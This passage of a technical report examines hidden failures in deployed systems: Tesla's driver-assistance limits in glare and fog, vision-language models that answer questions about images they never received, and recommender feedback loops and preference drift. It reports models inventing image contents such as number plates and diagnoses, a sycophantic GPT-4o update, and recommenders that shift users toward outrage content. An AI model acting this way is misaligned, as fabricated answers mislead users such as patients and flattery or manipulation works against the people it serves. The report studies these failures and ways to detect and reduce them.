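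Tesla also claims to have solved the glare problem in software. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Tesla has given the public few details, but the name suggests that the software uses the camera's raw measurements of light rather than a processed picture. This could help because processing can erase small differences in brightness. Suppose a sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and the processing divides them by 16, rounding down, to fit the 256 levels of an ordinary image. A white lorry at level 4,000 and the bright sky behind it at 4,010 would both end up at 250, so the lorry would be visible in the raw data but not in the processed image.

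Raw data, however, cannot show the difference between a lorry and the sky once glare has pushed the pixels to their maximum. In fog and dust, the contrast disappears before the light reaches the lens. Using raw data may therefore reduce the problem of glare but do little about fog and dust, the other two conditions in the investigation. NHTSA asks which cars have the technique, what tests support it, whether it would have helped in each crash, and whether Tesla changed the detector's alarm threshold because of it.

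Tesla's broader defence is its crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports the company's North American figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged. Tesla puts the US average at about 699,000 miles. The fairer comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves, with automatic emergency braking and similar features, which go about 2.1 million miles between major collisions. This reduces the advantage to a factor of about 2.5.

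These averages could be good even if the system had a serious fault in rare conditions such as fog. If 1% of miles are in poor visibility and the crash rate there is ten times as high as elsewhere, the overall rate rises by only 9%. The July letter requests mileage by month, driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so the answer alone will not be enough to calculate a crash rate for fog or glare.

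### Drivers who get no warning

Tesla's system depends on the driver to catch what the software misses. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also asks Tesla about 15 public statements, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when visibility is poor.

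Bad light may also weaken the checks on the driver. A cabin camera watches the driver's face and eyes, but Digital Trends notes that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the eyes. A low sun could therefore degrade the view of the road and also prompt the driver to put on sunglasses that disable the eye monitoring. Investigators have not reported this happening in these crashes.

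Simulators let researchers study silent failures without endangering anyone. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a moving simulator with a realistic cabin. Each driver experienced six failures in which the automated car did not respond to a hazard and gave no warning. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, it was hidden at first, for example behind a parked vehicle, and drivers had to infer it from the surroundings. The hazard or the clue to it was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

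The researchers assigned each driver to day or night and to one of four displays projected onto the view ahead:

- no extra information
- boxes around the objects the car had detected
- the path the car planned to take
- both boxes and path

During a failure, the display omitted the box around the hazard, showed the planned path running straight into the hazard, or both, so drivers could notice the failure themselves. After each event, they filled in questionnaires about their awareness of the situation, trust in the car and how safe they had felt. Sensors recorded their brain and muscle activity.

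Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 trials in the results table, or about 15%. Six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288 trials, so the table is incomplete. On average, drivers took over 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. A car that brakes hard at that moment stops just in time at 50 km/h but not at 60 km/h.

Darkness and hidden hazards made the task much harder. The odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day (95% confidence interval 6 to 40), a drop that would turn a 95% chance of taking over into a 56% chance. Drivers also reacted 0.6 seconds later at night. The odds were about 9 times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden, and drivers took over about a second earlier.

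The displays had less clear effects. Boxes around detected objects raised drivers' awareness scores by 0.6 points, compared with an overall average of 5.2. Showing the planned path, with or without boxes, increased trust, even though a failing car's path could lead into a pedestrian. Drivers with higher awareness scores took over more often, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped mainly by raising awareness. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted, so a successful takeover may itself have raised the score. The paper also contradicts itself, reporting lower awareness at night in its results but higher awareness in its discussion, which uses the higher figure to support a "night-time vigilance effect".

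A takeover in this experiment meant turning the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so the experiment does not show how many of the 85% of trials with a takeover would have avoided a crash. The drivers had practised with one silent failure beforehand and knew what might come, whereas a commuter whose car has worked for months probably reacts later. The experiment did not include fog or glare, which can blind the driver along with the cameras. Every failure was silent, so the experiment does not measure how many more drivers would have taken over in time after a warning.

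## Vision-language models that answer when the image is missing

The packing-house model cannot run without an image, so when the camera fails, the software has to send it something, even if only a black frame. A vision-language model accepts both images and text and replies in text, but it can also run on text alone. A user might attach an X-ray and ask whether it shows a fracture. If the X-ray is lost before it reaches the model, many of these models still answer the question as if they had received the image.

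### How an image gets lost

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. A vision encoder converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a learned projection turns these into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. The language model then receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence, with the image tokens first, and writes its reply. Without an image, the sequence is shorter, but no step fails and no software has to fill the gap with a default value.

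Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, name several ways a deployed model could receive a question without its image. An upload fails, the user forgets to attach the file, or a program drops the image from its request to the model. In a hospital, the archive's link to a scan might have expired, and the software might send the question without the scan. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, add cases where the wrong image arrives, such as a misrouted scan or an old screenshot. All of these are illustrations, not documented incidents.

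Ordinary software could catch a missing file by counting the attachments before it calls the model, but this check would miss a black image or another patient's scan.

### The mirage effect

Asadi and colleagues use "mirage effect" for a model that describes an image it never received, without expressing any doubt. To measure it, they wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories from brain scans to number plates, and sent them without any images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged each reply, which gave the mirage rate:

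mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that admit the image is missing or express uncertainty

On average across the categories, the models answered questions about missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked for a number plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer.

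The formula is looser than the definition because it counts every reply that the judge did not flag, including replies that treat the question as general knowledge and describe no picture. The researchers reduced this problem by adding "Answer based on the image." to questions that could be about either the image or general knowledge.

Every question also presupposes an image. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is an X-ray, and a model trained to be helpful may accept that. The mirage rate therefore doesn't measure how often these models invent images in everyday use, where most such questions come with their image. I would not discount it much for lost uploads, though, because those users also write as if the image were there.

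 A person who believes that the upload worked asks in just this way.

The wording around the question also affects how often models answer without an image. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Models reported the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through an API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of that difference.

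Developers can reduce the behaviour, at least for some questions. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and found that its o3 model still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. But according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking at first seemed more likely than earlier models to make up answers about missing images, partly because some prompts had strict format rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such a rule cannot say that the chart is missing, and programs that call a model often need replies in a fixed format.

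### Diagnoses without a scan

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without attaching any: a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but replies that named a disease outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

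The prompts in this test falsely stated that one file was attached and required a final diagnosis. The results therefore show what one model's mirages contain, not how often a patient with a failed upload would get one. In the main test, GPT-5 made the opposite error when it wrote a full report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and found no acute abnormality. A false alarm usually leads to another examination, which may expose the mistake, but a false all-clear may not lead to one.

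Good test scores do not rule out this failure. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when researchers removed the images. Some of that is luck. A model that scores 75% on yes/no questions with images would keep two-thirds of that accuracy by guessing at random. The paper also overstates the pattern when it claims that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. By its own counts, Gemini-3-Pro got 32% of one set of microscopy questions right without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

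In another experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its answers could only have come from patterns in the text, so a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a model uses the image.

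### Why training does not prevent it

Ahmed and colleagues trace the mirage effect to the way developers train these models. The training loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the correct answer. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher average loss than the best possible model that uses them, and the difference is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

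Here A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the average uncertainty given the image too. The difference is the information the image adds.

The image can add little information on average even when it is essential. If 10% of the X-rays in a set show a fracture, and each X-ray is always enough to tell whether there is one, the image adds 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if half showed a fracture and 0.08 bits if only 1% did. At 1%, a model that ignores the X-rays and always answers "no" misses every fracture, but its loss is close to the minimum.

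To test how predictable real questions are, Ahmed and colleagues gave five models 4,751 questions from ten fields without the images. At least one model answered correctly on 46.1% of them, but some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since each question had five attempts. With random guessing, at least one of five answers would be correct on 97% of yes/no questions and 70% of multiple-choice questions. The models reached only 86% and 61%, partly because one of them, GPT-5.5, returned an empty reply to most questions. The 17.5% they reached on open-ended questions is more informative, because those answers are hard to guess.

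The image also helped much more in some fields than in others. It raised average accuracy by about 1 percentage point on one set of expert medical questions and by 77 points on questions about scanned documents. Models do use images when the text offers few clues to the answer.

In the second part of the account, Ahmed and colleagues say that every training question comes with its proper image, so the loss never depends on what the model does without one. They suggest that the model then behaves as if it had filled in a likely image for the question. This would explain the alarming diagnoses, since people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy. However, they assumed this filling-in in their mathematics and did not observe it inside a model.

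### Probing the model's activations

Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for the behaviour in activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They studied a harder case, in which the model receives the image but ignores it. The reply alone does not reveal this, so they compared each reply with the one the model gave without the image. They labelled the reply mirage-like if both gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the one without the image stated that no image was visible.

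They then trained probes on two openly available models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. These probes are small classifiers that predict the label from a model's activations. To keep the probes from merely learning which topics tend to produce mirages, the researchers reworded each question several times and paired versions that had received opposite labels for the same image.

Simple probes of the models' main internal pathway were right 57–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the replies scored 45–67%, and in one comparison it came within about a percentage point of the probe. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image scored 71–97%. However, the labels also came from comparing the models' behaviour with and without the image, so some of this accuracy results from how the labels were made.

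Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other, it forms something like a false image internally. They offer this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational. Testing it would require changing the relevant activations and checking whether the mirages stop.

### Teaching models to decline

If the cause is a gap in the training data, developers can fill it. Ahmed and colleagues took 3,000 questions and paired each with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field, and a wrong one from another field. They trained models to answer when the image was right and to decline in the other three cases. In an earlier, separate stage, they trained the projection to match questions with their proper images.

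The method was applied in 15 training runs on ten models, and each was tested on 1,000 new questions. The share of black and wrong images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. This measure differs from the original mirage rate because every question came with an image, and a reply that correctly described a wrong image did not count as a mirage. The automatic judge was also too strict, reporting 39% mirages in a sample where human reviewers found 25%.

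Experiments with the second stage alone, on one model, show which examples matter:

| Training examples | Mirages, black image | Mirages, wrong image from same field | Mirages, wrong image from other field | Right images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
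| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% |

When trained only on correct images, the model answered almost everything. Adding black images to the training data fixed the problem only for black images, and training the model to refuse unanswerable questions did not teach it to refuse when the image was bad. These results support the idea that models answer because nobody has trained them on such inputs. The argument about the training loss has less support, because the training stage based on it, matching questions to images, raised this model's mirage rate from 45% to 73% when used alone.

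The trained models also refuse to answer more often when given the right image. Over four runs on the same model, the refusal rate on right images rose from 3% to an average of 15%, with a range of 4% to 25%. In the worst run on another model, the rate reached 44%, and accuracy on right images fell from 53% to 36%.

Whether the training is worth the extra refusals depends on how often images fail. If 100 of every 100,000 requests contain a black image, the average figures imply that training would prevent about 74 mirages and cause about 12,200 more refusals of good images. A simple check for black images would prevent nearly all of those mirages without the extra refusals. Training makes more sense for wrong images, which are harder to catch, but it also works less well on them. For wrong images from the same field, the four runs reduced mirages only from 38% to 24%. Training may also help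 with sensor degradation, since one trained model's refusals rose from 29% to 63% as the researchers blurred the right images.

A separate program can also check whether the image fits the question and block the model's answer if it does not, leaving the model itself unchanged. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested such a detector on 14 models and cut mirage rates from 57–75% to 7.5%. In a comparison by Ahmed and colleagues, a detector of this type matched their trained model on mirages, with a similar share of refusals. The trained model was more accurate when given the right images, at 45% compared with 38%, because a detector can block a wrong answer but not correct it.

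### Comparing answers with and without the image

A much simpler check, which needs no training or access to activations, is to run the same questions with and without their images and compare the answers. Asadi and colleagues point out that if removing the images hardly changes a model's answers, the model is not basing them on the images. They also report that a system for reading heart scans, which makes such comparisons before it replies, reduced its mirage rate to zero.

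When a model gives the usual answer to a single question, that is weak evidence that it ignored the image, because the usual answer is often right. If 10% of X-rays show a fracture, a model that reads every X-ray perfectly still matches a default "no" 90% of the time. In about 12% of tests with 20 randomly chosen X-rays, it would match on all 20. Testers learn more from X-rays with known fractures, because a model that reads them correctly has to answer "yes".

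A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the image either, because models generate text partly at random. Testers have to repeat each version of the input and check whether answers vary more between the two versions than within each. A consistent difference shows that the image affected the answer, but not that the model interpreted it correctly. A model that reports a missing image may still answer as if nothing were wrong when the image is black or the wrong one, so testers need to try those cases too.

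If a model in a live system gives the same answer with and without the image, the comparison does not show why. The upload may have failed, so neither run had the image, or the model may have received the image but not used it. Engineers need a record of what reached the model to tell these cases apart.

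## How changes in user preferences hide in behaviour logs

Engineers can look up what reached the model when an image goes missing, but they have no similar record of what users want. A recommender, the software that selects which products, films or articles to show each person, receives only clicks, purchases and ratings, and only for items it has shown.

### What the log leaves out

For any category of item, the number of clicks in the log depends on two factors:

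clicks per slot = share of slots given to the category × click rate when shown

The service sets the first factor. Users largely determine the second, though prices, photographs and position on the page also affect it. A customer who buys narrow trousers may like them best, or may have given up scrolling. If another customer would have bought wide trousers but never came across any, the log doesn't show it.

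Even ratings can misrepresent preferences, because people can approve of something in the moment that they do not want overall. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small trials with real users had gone well before the release, although some expert testers felt that something was off. This failure did not require any change in users' preferences, because the ratings were a poor measure of them from the start.

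### A change that the overall click rate hides

Suppose a service fills 95% of its slots with category A and 5% with category B, and users click on both 10% of the time. Then tastes move, and the click rates become 9% for A and 20% for B. The overall click rate is now

0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 20% = 9.55%

It has slipped by less than half a percentage point, although users now like B more than twice as much as A. If the click rates held, a service that showed only B would earn 20%. (They might not hold, because people tire of a category that fills the whole page.)

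With 10,000 slots a day, the service's daily clicks fall from about 1,000 to 955. The daily total varies by about 30 either way by chance, so a fall at least this large would happen on roughly one day in 15 without any change in taste. Over a month, the fall would clearly be too large to put down to chance, but click rates also move with paydays, promotions and the weather, and an analyst could easily blame one of those.

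The same log shows the change clearly if someone splits it by category and B still gets some slots. Clicks on B double from 50 to 100 a day, while chance moves them by only about 7.

### How retraining can keep B rare

The new log contains the new click rates, so the next round of training may fix the problem, depending on what the model learns from the log.

Many recommenders learn to predict the next item a user will click on. In the new log, 855 of every 955 clicks are on A, so predicting A is right about 90% of the time. If the service then gives most of its slots to the category most likely to be clicked, A keeps its 95% share. B appears only 500 times a day, so even if users clicked on it every time, it would get 500 clicks to A's 855.

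This is a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs shape the data by which it is later trained or judged. Other designs escape it, some quickly and some slowly:

| Rule for assigning slots after retraining | What the log supplies | What happens to B |
|---|---|---|
| The category with the most clicks gets 95% | 855 clicks against 100 | stays at 5% |
| Each category gets its share of the clicks | 89.5% against 10.5% | 10.5%, then 21%, 37% and 56% in later rounds |
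| The category with the higher click rate gets 95% | 9% against 20% | rises to 95% at once |
| The category with the higher click rate gets every slot, and B had none | 9% against an old estimate of 8% | stays at 0% |

The third rule works because it divides clicks by showings, which requires a log of what users saw as well as what they clicked on. It does not help in the last row, because B was never shown and the rule would have to divide by zero.

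*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) simulated the situation in the last row. Ten artificial users each had preferences about five qualities, such as formality and detail, and the system could choose among ten fixed options. After the system was trained, the simulation inverted every user's preferences, so that the favourites became the worst choices. A greedy system, which always picks the option with the highest predicted rating, averaged 0.711 on a scale from 0 to 1, while picking at random averaged 0.776. The greedy system received bad ratings for the options it had learned to pick, but these gave it little information about the options it never tried.

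A service can break the loop by giving a few slots to items its model ranks low. In this example, the service would lose no clicks by doing so at the old click rates, but it would usually lose some, because the model is usually right about most items. A later section covers random exposure as a diagnostic test.

### Changes that resemble a change of taste

A shift in the click rates does not have to mean that anyone's taste has changed. In the clothes shop, a rise in sales of wide trousers could have several causes:

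| What changed | Example | A clue in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | customers come to prefer a wider cut | the same people buy differently, and go on doing so |
| Season | wide linen trousers sell in June | sales rose in June last year too |
| Circumstances | a customer starts working from home | her purchases of shoes and shirts change as well |
| Mix of users | an advertisement attracts younger customers | long-standing customers buy as before |
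| The shop's own ranking | wide trousers move up the page, and people grow to like them | customers who saw a different ranking did not change |

None of these clues is conclusive. Recognising a seasonal pattern takes more than a year of data, and a customer's new job may last a month or a decade. Shared accounts and guest purchases make it hard to tell whether a customer's preferences have changed or someone else made the choices.

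A change in the mix of users can produce the same numbers as the two-category example. Suppose existing users still click on each category 10% of the time, but newcomers now make up a fifth of the traffic and click on A 5% of the time and on B 60%. The averages are then 9% for A and 20% for B, though no user's preferences have changed. If the service keeps showing mostly A and the newcomers leave, both click rates return to 10%, which looks like a recovery even though the service has lost a fifth of its traffic.

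Lasting and seasonal changes in taste call for different responses. After a lasting change, old purchases mislead the model, and engineers should reduce their influence. After a seasonal change, last winter's purchases will be useful again in a few months. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) describes a recommender trained with a penalty for changes in the direction of a user's tastes from one month to the next. This suits someone who moves steadily from casual to formal wear. Bae warns that the penalty may harm recommendations for people who alternate between summer and winter clothes, and advises weakening or removing it for them.

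### Whether measures of drift capture taste

Several recent papers report that preferences change fast. Bae analysed Amazon reviews of electronics, clothing, shoes and jewellery by 99,355 users with at least five interactions each. For each user, he compared the mix of product categories in each monthly window with the mix in the next, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ (H(P) + H(Q))

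P and Q are the two mixes, M is their average, and H measures in bits how spread out a mix is. The result is 0 if the two months have the same mix and 1 if they have no category in common. The average result was 0.795. The user had never before interacted with 92.2% of the items in a window. Bae concludes that changing preferences are the dominant pattern.

However, sparse data alone can produce such a number. A customer who likes five categories equally, never changes her mind and buys one thing a month would have an average divergence of 0.8. Each month's mix is a single category, so the divergence is 0 if she picks the same category twice running and 1 if she picks a different one, which she does four times out of five. With two purchases a month and ten equally liked categories, the average is 0.81. Her divergence would approach the correct value of zero only if she made many purchases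 a month.

Bae's users had an average of 5.7 monthly windows each, and he reports no baseline of this kind. He could have obtained one by randomly shuffling each user's purchases among the months and recalculating the divergence. Only the excess over the shuffled figure would be evidence of change. The 92.2% figure is an even weaker measure of taste, because people seldom buy, let alone review, the same camera or coat twice.

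The paper's own tests fit this doubt. Bae combined the divergence with two other measures into a drift score, then compared how recommenders did on users with high and low scores. SASRec, a widely used model that predicts the next item from a user's history, did better on users with high drift scores, although one would expect it to do worse if a high score meant that their tastes had changed. It scored 0.0623 for these users on a measure that rewards ranking the user's actual next item near the top of the list, compared with 0.0478 for users with low drift scores. Two other models, including MEMOIR, did best on users with low drift scores. The groups may differ in other ways, but the drift score does not reliably identify users whose old data mislead a recommender.

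*Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines drift differently, as points in a user's history where successive items differ in content, the time gap is long and the mix of categories shifts. This definition also measures behaviour, so someone who buys a bicycle lamp in March and a birthday present in May would probably register as drifting even if their preferences had not changed.

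They do offer more direct evidence that old behaviour can mislead. They gave a recommender called GLASS either 100 or 1,000 past items per user. With the longer history, GLASS ranked the right item in its top five 7.3% less often on one dataset and 33.7% less often on another. The length of the history hardly affected two other models. Outdated tastes could explain the drop for GLASS, but so could purchases that were irrelevant even when they were new.

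### Ninety days of Shopee's traffic

In *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared each day's interactions in homepage search on the shopping platform Shopee with those of the first day. The divergence kept rising over the whole period.

Wang and colleagues calculated the divergence from the ID numbers of items and users, so any new listing or visitor changes it. If listings that attract 1% of the interactions disappear each day and are replaced, only about 40% of the original mix is left after 90 days. The divergence from the first day is then about 0.6, even if every shopper still wants the same kinds of things. Wang and colleagues describe the change as turnover in the items and the audience, and do not present it as a measure of taste.

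Turnover can still make a model worse, which they also tested. Their recommenders contain an encoder, which converts a user's history into numbers that the rest of the model uses to rank items. They trained the encoder on the first 14 days, then either froze part of it or refreshed it daily. They tested each version on each new day's data before training on it, and measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

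A model with a frozen pretrained encoder slowly lost accuracy over 90 days, while the proposed method, which refreshes the encoder daily and keeps it separate from the rest of the model, held steady. The decline was not apparent after 28 days, when the frozen version had an AUC of 0.7835 for clicks and its daily-refreshed counterpart had 0.7841. A model that skipped pretraining but learned from each day's data had only 0.7806 at that point. A team that stopped checking after a month would have missed the decline.

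This is one of the better-documented recent examples of a recommender going stale, though the frozen models ran on recorded traffic rather than serving customers. In a two-week live trial in the first half of 2026, Shopee compared the new method with its existing system on more than ten million users each, and sales per user were 1.75% higher with the new method. Because the existing system also learned from new data every day, this gain doesn't measure how much sales would fall if a model went stale.

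### Adapting to change and the price of forgetting

The simplest way to adapt is to train only on recent data, but the service takes longer to learn about things it shows less often. To measure B's click rate of 20% with a typical error of one percentage point, the service needs to show B about 1,600 times. At 500 showings a day, this takes just over three days. A single item shown five times a day would need 320 days, and tastes may have changed again by then. A time window that suits A will therefore be much too short for most individual items.

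Engineers can also add new data without retraining the whole model. *RaSeRec* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) stores past user histories in a memory bank, each with the item the user chose next. For each new request, the system retrieves the histories most like the current user's and combines them with the model's own summary of that user. Engineers can add fresh histories at any time, but stale ones stay in the bank until someone removes them. The stored choices are also limited to items the service showed.

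PEARL, the method of Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, tries to forget selectively. Someone who starts to prefer detailed answers to short ones presumably still wants them to be accurate, so a system that discards everything it knows about this person has to learn about accuracy again for no reason. PEARL scores each option by

μ + γ ε σ

and picks the highest. Here μ is the predicted rating, σ is the model's uncertainty about options of that kind, ε is a running average of its recent errors for that user, and γ is a constant, usually 4. Suppose a familiar kind of answer has a predicted rating of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.02, and an unfamiliar kind has 0.6 and 0.1. With a recent error of 0.1, the scores are 0.708 and 0.64, and the user gets the familiar kind. If its rating then turns out to be 0.6 lower than predicted, ε rises to 0.45. Even before any other adjustment, the scores become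 0.736 and 0.78, and the system tries the unfamiliar kind.

When an error is larger than the user's running average, PEARL also raises σ for options similar to the one it got wrong, but leaves σ nearly unchanged for dissimilar options.

The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 cases in which a person had rated four answers and the ratings differed clearly. After training the system on half of each person's data, they inverted the ratings of a randomly chosen share of users, so that the answers those users had liked most became the ones they liked least. The system then repeatedly chose one of four answers and received only that answer's rating. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the tenth pass through the data.

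| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | Greedy, with updates | Never updated | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Updating the model matters most. When half of the users have inverted preferences, a model that is never updated does no better than chance, and when three-quarters do, it does clearly worse. It cannot recover, so it loses about the same amount on every interaction for as long as it runs. The greedy system recovers better here than in the simulation with ten fixed options, because new sets of answers keep coming up and it learns about alternatives without deliberately exploring.

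The price of forgetting shows in the comparison with methods that forget everything equally, again with half of the users inverted:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Reset all confidence when errors become large | 0.621 |
| Same as PEARL, but without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Reduce all confidence slightly after each interaction | 0.614 |
| Reduce all confidence ten times as fast | 0.581 |
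| Use only the last 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |

Fast, indiscriminate forgetting did worse than no forgetting, though the last row may exaggerate the gap. If the window counts interactions across all users, as the paper's description suggests, 1,000 interactions average less than one per user, and almost any method would struggle to learn individual tastes from that.

The test also differs from the situation PEARL is meant for, in which people change some of their preferences and keep the rest. The researchers selected some users and inverted all of their ratings at once, so the results provide little evidence about a person who now wants longer answers but still cares about accuracy.

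By the tenth pass, the system has had ten chances to learn from the same people and prompts, which a real service rarely gets. After a single pass, the greedy system led by 1.3 points (hundredths of the rating scale) with a quarter of the users inverted. With half inverted, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. PEARL led only with three-quarters inverted, by 4.7 points.

In another test, the ratings of three-quarters of the users changed gradually over three passes and then stayed fixed. The greedy system was ahead while the ratings were changing, but it finished at 0.605, compared with 0.641 for PEARL and 0.639 for PEARL without selective forgetting. Nearly all of PEARL's final advantage in this test therefore came from trying other options after errors.

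### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how common flu was in the United States. Its developers built it to predict the reports of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the system's figure for the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's, as *The Parable of Google Flu* recounts.

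News of a bad flu season frightens healthy people into searching for symptoms, so the same searches come to indicate less flu. This report calls such a change concept drift. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) accept that it may have contributed to Google Flu Trends' overestimates, but point out that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011, which one winter's alarm cannot explain.

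They think a more likely cause is that Google's own changes to its search engine altered how people searched. Google had begun to suggest additional search terms, and to list possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as a fever. Someone who searched for "fever" might then search for flu, adding to the count of flu searches.

Some of the error came from how the developers built the system rather than from any later change. They had selected their search terms from some 50 million candidates to fit 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by coincidence. They had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which matched the flu data only because both peak in winter. The first version of the system also missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Lazer and colleagues do not say how much of the later error came from each cause, and it would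 be very hard to tell from searches alone.

The correct figures, from the CDC, arrived about two weeks late. If the system's estimate for a past week was 8% and the CDC's figure turned out to be 4%, the developers could have halved the current estimate as a first correction. Lazer and colleagues found that continually recalibrating the system and combining it with the delayed CDC data would have improved substantially on either source alone, and could have largely corrected the system's errors.

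### Instacart in the pandemic

Instacart sends shoppers to supermarkets to collect customers' grocery orders and uses a model to predict whether each item will be in stock. In mid-March 2020, the predictions started to become less accurate. Fortune (2020) reports that the accuracy of a metric for how many items shoppers find in a store fell from 93% to 61%. This wording is imprecise, but if the figures are the share of correct predictions, errors became more than five times as common.

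Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with its chief technology officer, mentions bulk buying and a 500% increase in orders over the previous year. These changes in behaviour need not reflect new preferences, since people who expect empty shelves stock up on products they already use, such as flour or toilet paper.

Supply changed at the same time. Instacart says in a later engineering article that disrupted supply chains and labour shortages made stock levels fluctuate too quickly for its model. None of these accounts includes a breakdown of how much of the error came from customers and how much from suppliers. The two would be hard to separate using the model's records, where a shelf that shoppers have emptied looks the same as one that nobody refilled.

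Engineers soon noticed the failure, and Fortune reports that the fall in the metric alerted them. Instacart had unusually good labels, because it learns whether an item was there whenever a shopper scans it or marks it as "not found". A recommender doesn't get a similar report about which trousers a customer would have preferred. But even Instacart's labels depend partly on its own predictions, because the app warns customers when it predicts that an item is low in stock, so that they can pick something else. If many customers do, fewer shoppers look for the original item, and a mistaken warning may take longer to correct.

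### Systems that change what users want

In Google's case, the product changed what people did, but a recommender might also change what they like. Suppose a user clicks on 10% of ordinary articles and 8% of outrage-provoking ones, but develops a taste for the outrage-provoking ones after being shown ten, and then clicks on 15% of them. A system that maximises the chance of the next click shows ordinary articles and gets about 10 clicks from 100 slots. A system that maximises total clicks over all 100 slots shows outrage-provoking articles from the start. It gets 0.8 clicks from the first ten slots and 13.5 from the other 90, for a total of about 14.

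The second system's log looks excellent. Clicks rise, and the model predicts them well because it helped produce the taste it predicts. The log doesn't show whether the user would have developed this taste anyway.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using past interactions to model how users' preferences develop, then using that model to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift them. Designers would define which shifts they consider safe, and training would penalise the recommender for causing others. In simulations, this avoided manipulative behaviour while still generating engagement. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check the estimated preferences against the true ones, which is impossible with real people. The method also needs past logs varied enough to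 show how users respond to different recommendations.

It is also unclear which shifts should count as harmful. A music service that introduces a listener to jazz has changed her preferences, and she may be glad of it. The jazz was a poor recommendation by her old taste but a good one by her new taste. But if designers judge a system by users' new tastes, it can score well by creating tastes that are easy to satisfy.

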